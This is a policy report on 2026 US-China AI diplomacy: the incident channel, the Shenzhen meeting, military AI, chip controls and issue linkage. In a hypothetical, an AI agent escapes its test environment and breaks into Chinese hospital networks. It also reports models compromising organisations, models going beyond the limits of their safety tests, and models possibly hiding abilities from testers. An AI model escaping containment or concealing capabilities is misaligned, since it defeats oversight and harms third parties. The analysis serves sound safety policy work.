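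A few hours after Trump's post, Xi stood next to him and said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to "manage AI for good" and keep its development "always under human control". Roytburg noticed that speakers at the Security Council, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, had used almost the same words the day before. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since Xi had already affirmed in Lima in 2024 that humans should control nuclear decisions. His new statement was much broader, but he did not say what human control would require of a developer or how another country could check it.

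Xi went further in the talks, according to *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He said the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, which sounds like a complaint about export controls. He also wanted them to continue their AI dialogue and work together to prevent misuse. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more.

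A warning channel suited both presidents because Trump could accept it without imposing new rules on American companies, and Xi could present it as responsible management of AI. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, soon wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

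### The two lists of results

The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. On 26 September, China's Foreign Ministry published a one-page list of eight results, which Xinhua reproduced in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| Subject | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
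|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Warning channel | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
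| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |
| Tariffs | More favourable treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction | A "reciprocal tariff reduction" of $30 billion |
| Coal | China plans to import at least 10 million tonnes in both 2027 and 2028 | Not mentioned |
| Rare earths | Work continues on American concerns about shortages | Not mentioned |

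The sentences on AI are not a joint statement, but they are so similar that officials had probably agreed on the wording. This was an improvement on the Beijing summit in May, when neither government's written results mentioned AI.

They differed most visibly over the name. The Korea Times explained that Trump dislikes "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound "fake". The White House said Xi agreed to the new term, but China's list uses "AI" throughout.

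AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses human abilities, while the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. An official who read the American text in the researchers' sense might think that an accident with an ordinary model did not qualify for a warning through the channel. The Chinese text is less likely to be misread this way.

The dates differ slightly too. "By November" could mean before the month began, and Sputnik translated it that way in Chinese. China's list specifies November itself. AI was seventh of the eight results on that list, between the arrest of drug suspects and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta.

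### What the public texts say about the channel

Only Bessent's proposal in New York described a trigger. It covered AI incidents that count as national security events, and neither government repeated that condition in its list. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough and what kind of notice each side would give. It is also unclear whose security counts, since an American system could do great damage in China without threatening the United States.

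Neither list names a sender. Bessent negotiated the channel, but an American intelligence or cybersecurity agency would probably learn of an incident before the Treasury did. The company that made the system might know even earlier, but neither text requires companies to tell their governments anything.

It is equally unclear which Chinese agency would receive the messages. He Lifeng led the Chinese side in New York, the Foreign Ministry published the result, and other Chinese agencies regulate the internet and investigate hacking. The two governments have not said whether anyone will staff the line at night, which language the messages will use, or how quickly the receiver must reply.

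They have also left out what happens after a warning. The sender does not have to provide evidence or stop the system that caused the problem. The receiver does not have to keep the information confidential, and could publish it or use it to justify sanctions.

Military systems may be covered by a separate arrangement. According to the Chinese list, the two countries' armed forces will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If a military AI system failed, officials would first have to decide whether to use the AI incident channel or the military one.

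### A hypothetical incident

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that can find and exploit flaws in software. At 9 p.m. on a Friday in California, the agent escapes from its test environment and breaks into the network of a hospital group in Chengdu, where it is noon on Saturday. The hospitals' laboratory systems stop working.

The company's engineers notice on Saturday morning. They may spend hours finding out where the agent went, and the lawyers may advise waiting until they know more. Under the September texts, the American government might hear nothing meanwhile. The White House reduced that risk in October, when its new AI task force told developers to report security incidents.

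Officials in Washington then have to decide whether this is a national security event. No American has been harmed, so anyone who doesn't want to embarrass an American company, or to admit what an unreleased model can do, has a respectable argument for not sending a warning.

If they decide to send one, they need to settle who will write it and who will approve it, because the Treasury knows the Chinese officials but the cybersecurity agencies know the facts. By the time they agree, it is probably Sunday in China. If the message goes to He's staff, the staff then have to find the people who can isolate the hospitals' network.

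By then Chinese investigators may have traced the attack to American servers. They could reasonably suspect an American intelligence operation, and a warning at that point would look like an excuse. The company's records might show that the attack was an accident, but they would also reveal the software flaws the agent used. The two governments have no agreed way to share such evidence safely.

Even if China believes the warning, it will want the company to shut down the agent and confirm that no copies are still running. The Americans have not promised to make the company do either.

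The process is most likely to fail when Washington decides whether to call, because every later step depends on that decision. The two governments could easily reduce that risk by agreeing on a short list of example incidents that always require a warning, wherever the damage occurs. They could write the list without disclosing anything about their models.

### The comparison with the nuclear hotline

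Berkowitz reports that some people have compared the AI channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The original link between Washington and Moscow used teleprinters, machines that send and print text, rather than telephones. The two governments agreed to set it up in a memorandum signed in June 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio connection through Tangier as a backup.

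The memorandum made each government responsible for promptly delivering any message to its own leader, which settled who would send and receive messages. It did not define an emergency, because the leaders could decide for themselves when to write.

A second agreement, in 1971, required each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owned the weapon had to try to make it harmless. The two governments were to use the 1963 link for urgent messages.

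The United States and China could copy much of this by naming the offices at each end, promising to deliver messages quickly and sending regular test messages. They could add a definition of incidents later, as the Americans and Soviets did after eight years. But even the 1963 memorandum contained far more practical detail than the United States and China published in September 2026.

Responsibility for an AI accident would be harder to assign than responsibility for a nuclear one. Governments own all nuclear weapons and know how many they have. Private companies build most of the advanced AI models, and anyone can copy an open-weight model and run it in a third country. If a criminal in Brazil caused a disaster with a Chinese model, for example, it is unclear whether China should send the warning, or whether it would know that one was needed.

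### The trade results

The United States and China extended their trade truce by two months, from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) observed that the short extension left the main disputes over tariffs, purchases, rare earths and technology restrictions to the next round of talks. Companies would keep the lower tariffs for the time being but could not plan far ahead.

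The new Board of Trade will handle the tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, mostly goods such as farm products and holiday decorations, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). China's planned purchase of 10 million tonnes of coal is only about 2 per cent of its annual coal imports.

Bessent said on 23 September that China was buying the agreed 25 million tonnes of soybeans but was behind on its pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods. Setting a figure did not guarantee that China would keep its promise, but it gave him something to compare with the purchases. The only part of the AI agreement that outsiders can check in the same way is the date of the next exchange.

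Neither government publicly made the AI channel depend on the trade results, but the AI exchange planned for November would overlap with negotiations to replace or extend a truce due to expire in January.

### What became of climate

Climate was not among China's eight results. According to The Korea Times, the presidents' discussion of energy was mainly about fuel. Besides the coal purchases, Trump urged Xi to produce more refined petroleum to stabilise world supply. American energy prices were high before the midterm elections in November, and Iran was asserting control over the Strait of Hormuz.

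The Sunnylands climate statement accompanied the Woodside summit in 2023, but the September 2026 summit produced results on AI and not on climate. China had little reason to press for more on climate after Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement a second time.

The coal purchases probably matter more as a political signal than for their effect on the climate. American coal is likely to replace coal that China would otherwise have mined or bought elsewhere, so total emissions may hardly change.

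### Disagreement over the result

Before the White House published its fact sheet, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the American Institute for Security and Technology wrote that the summit had ended "without a formal AI agreement". This is still true, because neither side signed anything on AI. They argued in the title of their article that Washington and Beijing needed "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis.

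Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more encouraged by the summit as a whole. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". China officially described the new AI dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

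Roytburg saw a contradiction in American policy because Trump publicly rejected guardrails while his Treasury secretary proposed a formal channel to China. Kratsios would presumably reply that a government can exchange warnings without accepting international rules. That distinction is reasonable but may be hard to maintain, because officials who try to define an incident will have to discuss which AI behaviour is unacceptable, and that is close to discussing a standard.

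Wang's argument is stronger for trade than for AI. The trade consultations had reached their eighth round and had produced tariff cuts and an extended truce. The two governments had held the AI dialogue only once, as part of one of those rounds, and the channel was not yet operating. On 10 November, more than six weeks after the summit, Bessent still said the two governments planned to establish it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

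## The Shenzhen meeting of November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, their third meeting of the year. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions. Neither point appears in the official Chinese account of the meeting. Officials were also due to hold a separate round of AI talks that month, but there is no public report that they did.

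### The preparations

In late October, US and Chinese officials were discussing whether to make cooperation on AI one of the agreed outcomes of the leaders' meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

The fullest public description of what China might want came from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster. In its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss on AI in November"), a person involved in the Chinese negotiations said that time had been very short in September, so the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. Yuyuan Tantian suggested that they first define a "major risk" and decide which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They could then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen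 if a government failed to report one. It also called for China to take a full part in the discussion and for more countries to be heard.

These were a commentator's suggestions, not an official agenda. But agreement on definitions and reporting rules would have filled most of the gaps in the September texts on the AI incident channel. The call to involve more countries was less likely to appeal to the US government, since Trump opposed global control of AI.

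Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could start building trust with China while the federal government moved more slowly. Many of the leading American AI companies are in California, so state officials might usefully compare safety rules with their Chinese counterparts, but they could not run a warning line between the two national governments.

Bessent gave the American view in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare approaches to testing advanced models before release and to keeping human judgment "firmly in command". Sputnik quoted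 him as saying that work on the dialogue had begun on Trump's instructions, and that the dialogue should protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings.

Testing before release was a more specific subject than the "risks and benefits" on which the two governments had promised to exchange views in September. Bessent's tone had also changed. In May he spoke of spreading American practices around the world, whereas an exchange implies that the Americans might learn something too. Officials could, for example, describe how they test a model for dangerous biological capabilities without handing over the model or the results. However, Bessent was describing what he expected, and China had not publicly agreed to discuss testing. He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

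### Trump's "minimum guardrails"

The American and Chinese presidents talked for about an hour on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, which China was hosting. Trump then told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and were both strongly interested in it. "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," he said, but added that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

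Two governments can easily agree that some minimum is desirable if neither has to define it. One might mean a ban on helping terrorists make biological weapons, and the other a rule that companies must register their models. Without a definition, nobody can tell whether a company or a government has broken the agreement.

Trump had been less willing in September, when he wrote that America's guardrail was its Department of Justice. But on the day he met Xi, he also said he opposed strong rules meant to control super intelligence and would not allow them. Euronews contrasted the two presidents' positions in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump's remarks are compatible if the guardrails are voluntary, or if each country sets its own. They leave little room for a common standard that American companies would have to follow.

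### The Chinese account

China published its readout through the state news agency, Xinhua, as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In it, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more "to guard against safety risks" of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He raised AI after trade, drugs, illegal migration and online fraud.

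The readout presents this as Xi's view of what the countries should do. It does not record an agreement on AI or mention guardrails or military decisions. Xi had used almost the same words about human control at the White House in September, so they are not a sign that the two presidents settled anything new in Shenzhen.

A longer Chinese-language version of Xinhua's report, which China's internet regulator put on its website, includes more of Trump's reply, in which he said he wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The Chinese text translates "super intelligence" literally in Trump's remarks but uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI in Xi's. In September the White House said that Xi had agreed to adopt the new name, but two months later Chinese officials were still using it only when they quoted Trump.

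The only new agreement that appears in both accounts is to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", the phrase Xi had persuaded Trump in May to adopt for the two countries' relationship. The plan could include AI, but China's account does not describe the plan's contents.

### The reported agreement on military AI

Bessent described the military agreement to CNBC on 20 November, after returning to Washington. He said that under it a human should always take part in "any military decisions" made by super intelligence, which should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He later said in the interview that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that he counted this among the main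 achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

Bessent's three descriptions do not mean the same thing. Suppose a commander orders a swarm of armed drones into the Taiwan Strait, and the drones' software then chooses targets for six hours without human approval. This would satisfy his last version, because a human launched the operation, but it would break his first, because the software was making military decisions by itself. It would break the rule on "major military actions" if each strike counts as major, but not if only the operation as a whole does.

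The difference matters because armed forces have much more use for AI in choosing targets than in deciding whether to start a war. A rule that covers only the launch would not apply to most of that use.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new statement covers more types of weapons but is weaker in almost every other way.

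| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | The use of nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions" or "major" operations, depending on the sentence |
| What humans must do | "Maintain human control" | Be "involved" |
| Reference to AI | None in the sentence itself | Explicit |
| American source | White House readout | A television interview with the Treasury secretary |
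| Chinese source | Foreign Ministry readout, in identical English | No matching statement in the readout |
| Means of checking | None | None announced |

"Involved" is a weaker requirement than "control". An officer who types in coordinates, or watches a screen while the software works, is involved in the operation even if he cannot stop it. Bessent was speaking off the cuff about a subject outside his department and may not have chosen the word carefully, which is a reason to want a written text.

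Both governments published the Lima sentence, so either could quote it to the other. Washington cannot use Bessent's remarks in the same way, because Beijing's readout contains no such promise.

Xi may have agreed. A Chinese readout can leave out something he accepted, as the first one from Lima did, and Bessent, who was in Shenzhen, had little reason to invent an agreement that Beijing could deny. But it is perhaps more likely that Xi repeated his general view that humans should control AI, Trump agreed, and Bessent later described the exchange as more definite than it was.

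The agreement would also need the armed forces to carry it out. Xinhua named four Chinese officials who were at the meeting: Xi's chief of staff, the foreign minister, the vice premier for the economy and the Communist Party chief of Guangdong province. None of them commands troops, though the list was incomplete. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that by 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

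### The missing round of AI talks

In September, both governments promised another exchange on AI by November. No government statement or news report gives a date for it, names anyone who attended, or describes a result.

Some exchange on AI may still have taken place. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the dialogue, were both in Shenzhen for the presidents' meeting and could have discussed AI there. The two governments may also count the presidents' own conversation as the exchange. But in an hour that also covered tariffs, farm goods, Taiwan and Iran, the presidents could not have settled how to define a serious incident or how to test a model before its release.

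Either officials met in private and gave up the chance to show that they had kept the promise, or they did not meet and the dialogue missed its first deadline within about two months, apparently without complaint from either government.

### Tariffs and soybeans

The Board of Trade, which the two governments had agreed to set up in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. China's commerce ministry announced this on the day of the presidents' meeting and said a working group on farm trade would meet soon, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

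Trump told Xi that the board, which had met only once, had already brought "greater balance to a very lopsided relationship". American officials had warned before the trip that there would be no agreement on tariff cuts to announce, and Bessent reported only a "robust discussion" of trade.

Trump also asked Xi to "do more for our farmers" and spoke of China's "insatiable appetite". His party had just lost the midterm elections, including in farming states. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that starting with something easy could build trust. Another advantage of farm sales is that a Chinese state company can buy more soybeans without revealing anything about China's technology.

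Russian President Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for a separate meeting in Shenzhen, and the three announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

### The new chip controls

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on AI chips. The existing rules restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and use them over the internet.

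Under the new rule, sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because Washington fears that buyers there will pass them on. Many American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives 19 November, the day of the presidents' meeting, as the date the rule took effect. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay. The law firm is the better source, though some parts of the rule may start later than others.

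The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, announced the rule but, unusually, described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). Bessent's department therefore wrote new limits on China's access to computing power in the same weeks that he was preparing to discuss AI safety with China. He had recently admitted to differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, but played them down after the trip.

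The rule also followed a scandal at Nvidia, the main American maker of AI chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after news of his affair with a businesswoman whom American security services reportedly suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's Foreign Ministry called the spying accusations "groundless". Bessent said the matter did not come up between the presidents.

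Beijing had another grievance that week, because the United States had signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. On 16 November, a reporter asked whether this would affect the summit. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" groups in AI but said the two sides were still in contact about the meeting (China News Service, 2026).

### Why the meeting went ahead

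China went ahead with the meeting despite the chip rule, and its readout does not mention chips. The Chinese readouts of the meetings at Woodside in 2023 and in Lima in 2024 had recorded Xi's complaints about American technology controls. In Shenzhen, according to Xinhua, he asked only that the two countries address each other's concerns on trade.

This could mean that both governments have learned to keep talking about AI while they fight over chips, as American officials hope. Bessent told CNBC that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI, and in the same interview he called for American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

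But Xi had strong reasons to see Trump whatever Washington did about chips. He was hosting leaders from around the Pacific, and a cancelled meeting with the most powerful of them would have spoiled the event. He greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since he took power in 2012. He also wanted the tariff cuts, and the trade truce had less than two months to run. The meeting probably went ahead because of this other business. The talks on AI benefited from being on the same agenda, but there is little evidence that AI alone would have kept the presidents talking.

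China may also have cared less about some of the chips than it once did. The most advanced chip it could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, and Bessent noted a "paucity of orders" because Chinese companies were trying to develop their own chips. But Chinese companies were also renting computing power abroad, which they would not pay for if they had enough at home. The new rule could therefore harm Chinese developers more than another limit on chips they were not buying.

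Meetings of officials are a better test than a summit of whether AI talks can withstand new chip controls, because they are easier to postpone. When China suspended climate talks in 2022, the envoys and their staff stopped meeting. The lack of any report on the November AI round is consistent with a quiet postponement of that kind, but equally with poor preparation or a private meeting. Nobody involved has blamed the chip rule.

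### What was pending on 6 December

The deal to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction was still unfinished on 6 December 2026. Reuters expected Trump and Xi to decide on it at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the unfinished tariff deal, the chip controls and Washington's changing politics as tests of how long the goodwill would last.

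BigGo Finance reported that the presidents had agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the trade truce, but Reuters treated its future as another question to be settled in Miami, and the Chinese readout does not mention it. Unless the governments announce an extension, the truce ends on 10 January 2027.

Trump was due to host the G20 summit in Miami. As early as July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said Washington was cutting back the G20's own agenda and saw the event as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet. Bessent said he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view".

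The easiest AI result to produce in Miami would be a written version of what Bessent had described on television. The two governments would need to include the same sentence in both readouts, as in Lima, and agree on what "major" and "involved" meant. They had announced no plan to do this. If the presidents left Miami without extending the truce, the negotiators who were also supposed to be running the AI dialogue would have less than four weeks before it expired.

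## Whether tying AI safety to trade and climate helps

Governments can discuss AI safety and trade at the same meeting without making either depend on the other. The United States and China did so in New York in September 2026, when, according to China Daily, their teams discussed AI during trade consultations. Issue linkage makes progress on one issue depend on progress on another. Its clearest example since 2023 is the Technology Prosperity Deal, which Britain and the United States made conditional on progress in trade. Some of the benefits people expect from linkage require only that both issues be on the same agenda.

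### How linkage can create or destroy an agreement

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that in most well-known attempts at linkage, governments seemed to be using their power on one issue to get their way on another. They pointed out that linkage could also benefit both sides because, as in ordinary trade, two countries may gain from a package even if each would reject part of it on its own.

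Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, studied an example of linkage through power. Between 1969 and 1972, President Richard Nixon got Japan to limit its textile exports to the United States by linking the limits to the return of Okinawa, a Japanese prefecture that American forces still occupied. Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea also threatened the American textile industry, and Nixon had similar leverage over them, but he refused to link textiles to security in those negotiations. Musgrave concludes that a leader's ability to resist linkage may matter more than the ability to force it.

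*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) argues that adding a subject to a negotiation can make an agreement possible, but can also rule out one that was possible before. It also complicates the talks, since negotiators need more information and may discover connections they had not expected. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) discusses linkage for environmental problems, where countries commit to negotiating on the environment and a related economic subject together.

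### A worked example

Suppose state A wants a channel for warnings about AI incidents, and state B wants A to cut its tariffs. The numbers show how much each state would gain or lose.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Warning channel alone | +3 | -1 |
| Tariff cut alone | -1 | +3 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

State B would reject the channel if it were offered alone, perhaps because B would have to admit embarrassing accidents. State A would reject the tariff cut if it were offered alone, because its producers would lose sales. Each state gains 2 from the two combined, so both accept the package.

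Then a recession hits A's industry, and A loses 4 from the tariff cut instead of 1. A's total is now 3 - 4 = -1, so it withdraws from the package and the warning channel ends too, although nothing about AI has changed. A benefits from the package only while it loses less from the tariff cut than the 3 it gains from the channel.

Linkage has not left A worse off than separate negotiations would have, because B would never have accepted the channel alone. If the channel were instead worth +1 to each state, both would accept it without a tariff cut, and linking the two would only add risk. A's total from the package would be 1 - 1 = 0, and after the recession it would be 1 - 4 = -3. A would then reject the package, and both states would lose a channel they wanted.

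B might still demand the link, since it would get a tariff cut by pretending not to want the channel. A's best response would be to offer the channel alone and wait.

The original package has another weakness. Once A has cut its tariffs, B would be better off by 1 if it stopped answering the line. A could restore the tariffs as punishment, but it might not discover that B had stopped answering until an emergency.

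Whether linkage makes sense for the United States and China therefore depends largely on whether both want AI safety measures for their own sake. Experts disagree on this, especially about China.

### The case for linkage

Trade brings leaders together, and a technical subject can gain political support when they attend to it. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, said even a limited dialogue needed a "green light from the top in China". Presidents gave that approval at summits in Woodside in 2023 and Beijing in 2026, which also dealt with the economy.

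However, leaders have little time for details. Before the Washington summit, the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* expected AI to be just one of many items on the agenda. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that a leader's endorsement without capable agencies behind it "produces a channel, not a process". The AI incident channel fits that description so far, since the two governments announced it without saying who would run it.

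The two governments could also add AI to their existing trade meetings without first agreeing on a new body. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has a small staff, and Asia Society expects that coordinating the many American agencies that deal with AI will stretch it. Regular trade meetings also did not ensure regular AI meetings, as there is no public report of the AI round due in November.

The strongest argument for linkage in the strict sense is that it lets governments trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another. At Woodside, for example, China agreed to fentanyl controls in exchange for sanctions relief. A similar deal for AI is harder to design because China has most often asked for access to chips, which could help its developers build the dangerous models that the United States wants to control.

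Research on other subjects gives limited guidance. In Musgrave's summary of earlier work, one scholar found that linking issues in trade organisations had sped up the opening of farm markets. Another found little evidence that creditors get governments to repay debts by threatening their trade.

### The case against linkage

Opponents of tying AI safety to trade fear that a tariff dispute could stall safety work. The US suspension of the Technology Prosperity Deal in December 2025 supports their concern, because the disputes behind it were unrelated to testing AI models.

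Keeping the subjects separate only partly protects talks, though. China suspended climate talks with the United States over Taiwan in August 2022, although Washington had insisted that climate was a separate subject. Discussing AI alongside other business can even protect AI talks. This may have happened in Shenzhen, where the presidents met despite the American chip controls of 16 November.

Another objection is that governments will use safety as a bargaining chip. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, says American officials should walk away if their Chinese counterparts only want to exchange safety measures for looser export controls. He argues that safety work requires "a genuine and sustained desire to tackle the issues". A reluctant concession would not produce that desire, as State B's unanswered line illustrates.

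MacCarthy and Schonander apply the same rule to American negotiators, who they say should neither use safety talks to hold back Chinese models nor offer chips in return for Chinese limits on open-source releases.

Beijing has also set conditions for AI talks, or at least allowed its media to do so. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that at the end of August 2026, the state broadcaster's commentary account Yuyuan Tantian said "substantive" talks could begin only after Washington proved that American AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Officials discussed AI in New York three weeks later, though there was no public sign that Washington had met the condition.

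A ban on trading concessions also limits governments to measures that both sides already want. In Lima in 2024, that was enough for the United States and China to agree on a sentence about nuclear weapons, which neither had to change its plans to honour. Shared interest may not be enough for measures that would slow a company down or expose its mistakes.

Opponents also worry that trade talks involve the wrong officials. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in the United States and China, where people who cannot test advanced models hold most of the power. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency and laboratories have assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret environment since April 2024, but they do not conduct diplomacy. In China, the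 commerce ministry conducts the trade talks but cannot direct the armed forces, the security services or the agencies that plan the economy. China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes is a network that does no testing itself, though several of its members do.

Moving AI out of the trade talks would not close this gap. The 2024 Geneva meeting dealt only with AI, and its delegations were still badly matched. Trade officials could handle AI safety if they brought the testers and gave them time to talk.

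### Whether to talk at all

Some experts doubt the value of the talks, whatever else is on the agenda. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control official at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, is among the former American officials who value them for the insight they give into China. According to Chow, Chu also mentioned that the United States might exploit the vulnerabilities it learned about. Chinese officials who read this would have good reason to say less in the talks.

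Sheehan gives a reason to talk that could appeal to both sides. Leaders who know nothing about the other country's testing and safeguards will assume it is ignoring safety to win. Officials can correct this mistake without trusting each other's promises. An American might ask how Chinese testers check whether a model is hiding an ability. A detailed answer would show that someone had worked on the problem, even if it did not prove that every Chinese company ran the test.

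Chinese experts have more to contribute than they did in 2024. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said their results were similar to his company's.

McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, makes the strongest sceptical case in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026. He argues that Beijing worries more about falling behind the United States than about terrorists with dangerous models, and sees safety talks as a way to get technology. He also thinks an agreement to limit China's models would be impossible to verify. He doesn't see the nuclear statement as a precedent for other agreements, because he thinks there is no other military use of AI that both countries would willingly give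 up.

McGuire would accept talks, but he wants them to deal only with safety while the United States closes every loophole in its export controls. He estimated that China was eight months behind in AI and thought that tighter controls could widen the gap to eighteen or twenty-four months. In his view, China would then fear American models enough to accept limits on its own models in exchange for modest limits on American ones. It would also be more likely to comply, because it would expect superior American AI to catch it cheating.

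McGuire would keep chips off the agenda but still use American power over chips to get concessions on safety. Tollison and Willett found this kind of linkage behind most well-known cases. It could work if the United States pulled far enough ahead. However, according to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October 2026 that the best Chinese models were about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with 15 per cent earlier in the year. A gap in scores can't be converted precisely into months of lead, and companies may have stronger models that they have not released. Still, the gap was narrowing, while McGuire's plan required it to widen.

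He also points out that the United States and the Soviet Union made no progress on nuclear agreements until the Cuban missile crisis frightened them both, an experience that Chinese leaders have not had. The accidents of summer 2026 may have been a mild version of that experience. According to the German Marshall Fund, Anthropic found that its models had compromised three organisations in July, and models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot also went beyond the limits of their safety tests, so both countries now have accidents of their own to discuss.

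Other sceptics expect China to use long negotiations to delay changes it dislikes. Kimmel accepts that China has this incentive but does not think it makes cooperation pointless. Washington can also limit the harm from delays by continuing to act during the talks, as it did with the November chip controls.

The criticism that talks produce only empty words is harder to answer. Sheehan would treat a binding agreement as a bonus and judge the talks by whether each country gets better at building AI safely. That is a realistic aim, but officials can always say they understand each other better. A stricter test would be whether testers in one country had changed a procedure because of something they learned from the other country.

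### Which subjects are safer to discuss

Sceptics also worry that cooperation on safety will leak useful knowledge. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines how far this depends on the subject. Its 22 co-authors, who include Singer and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged how serious four possible harms from working with a rival would be in each of four areas of research. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a "backdoor" in shared software.

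| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for the rival | Exposure of secrets | Chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
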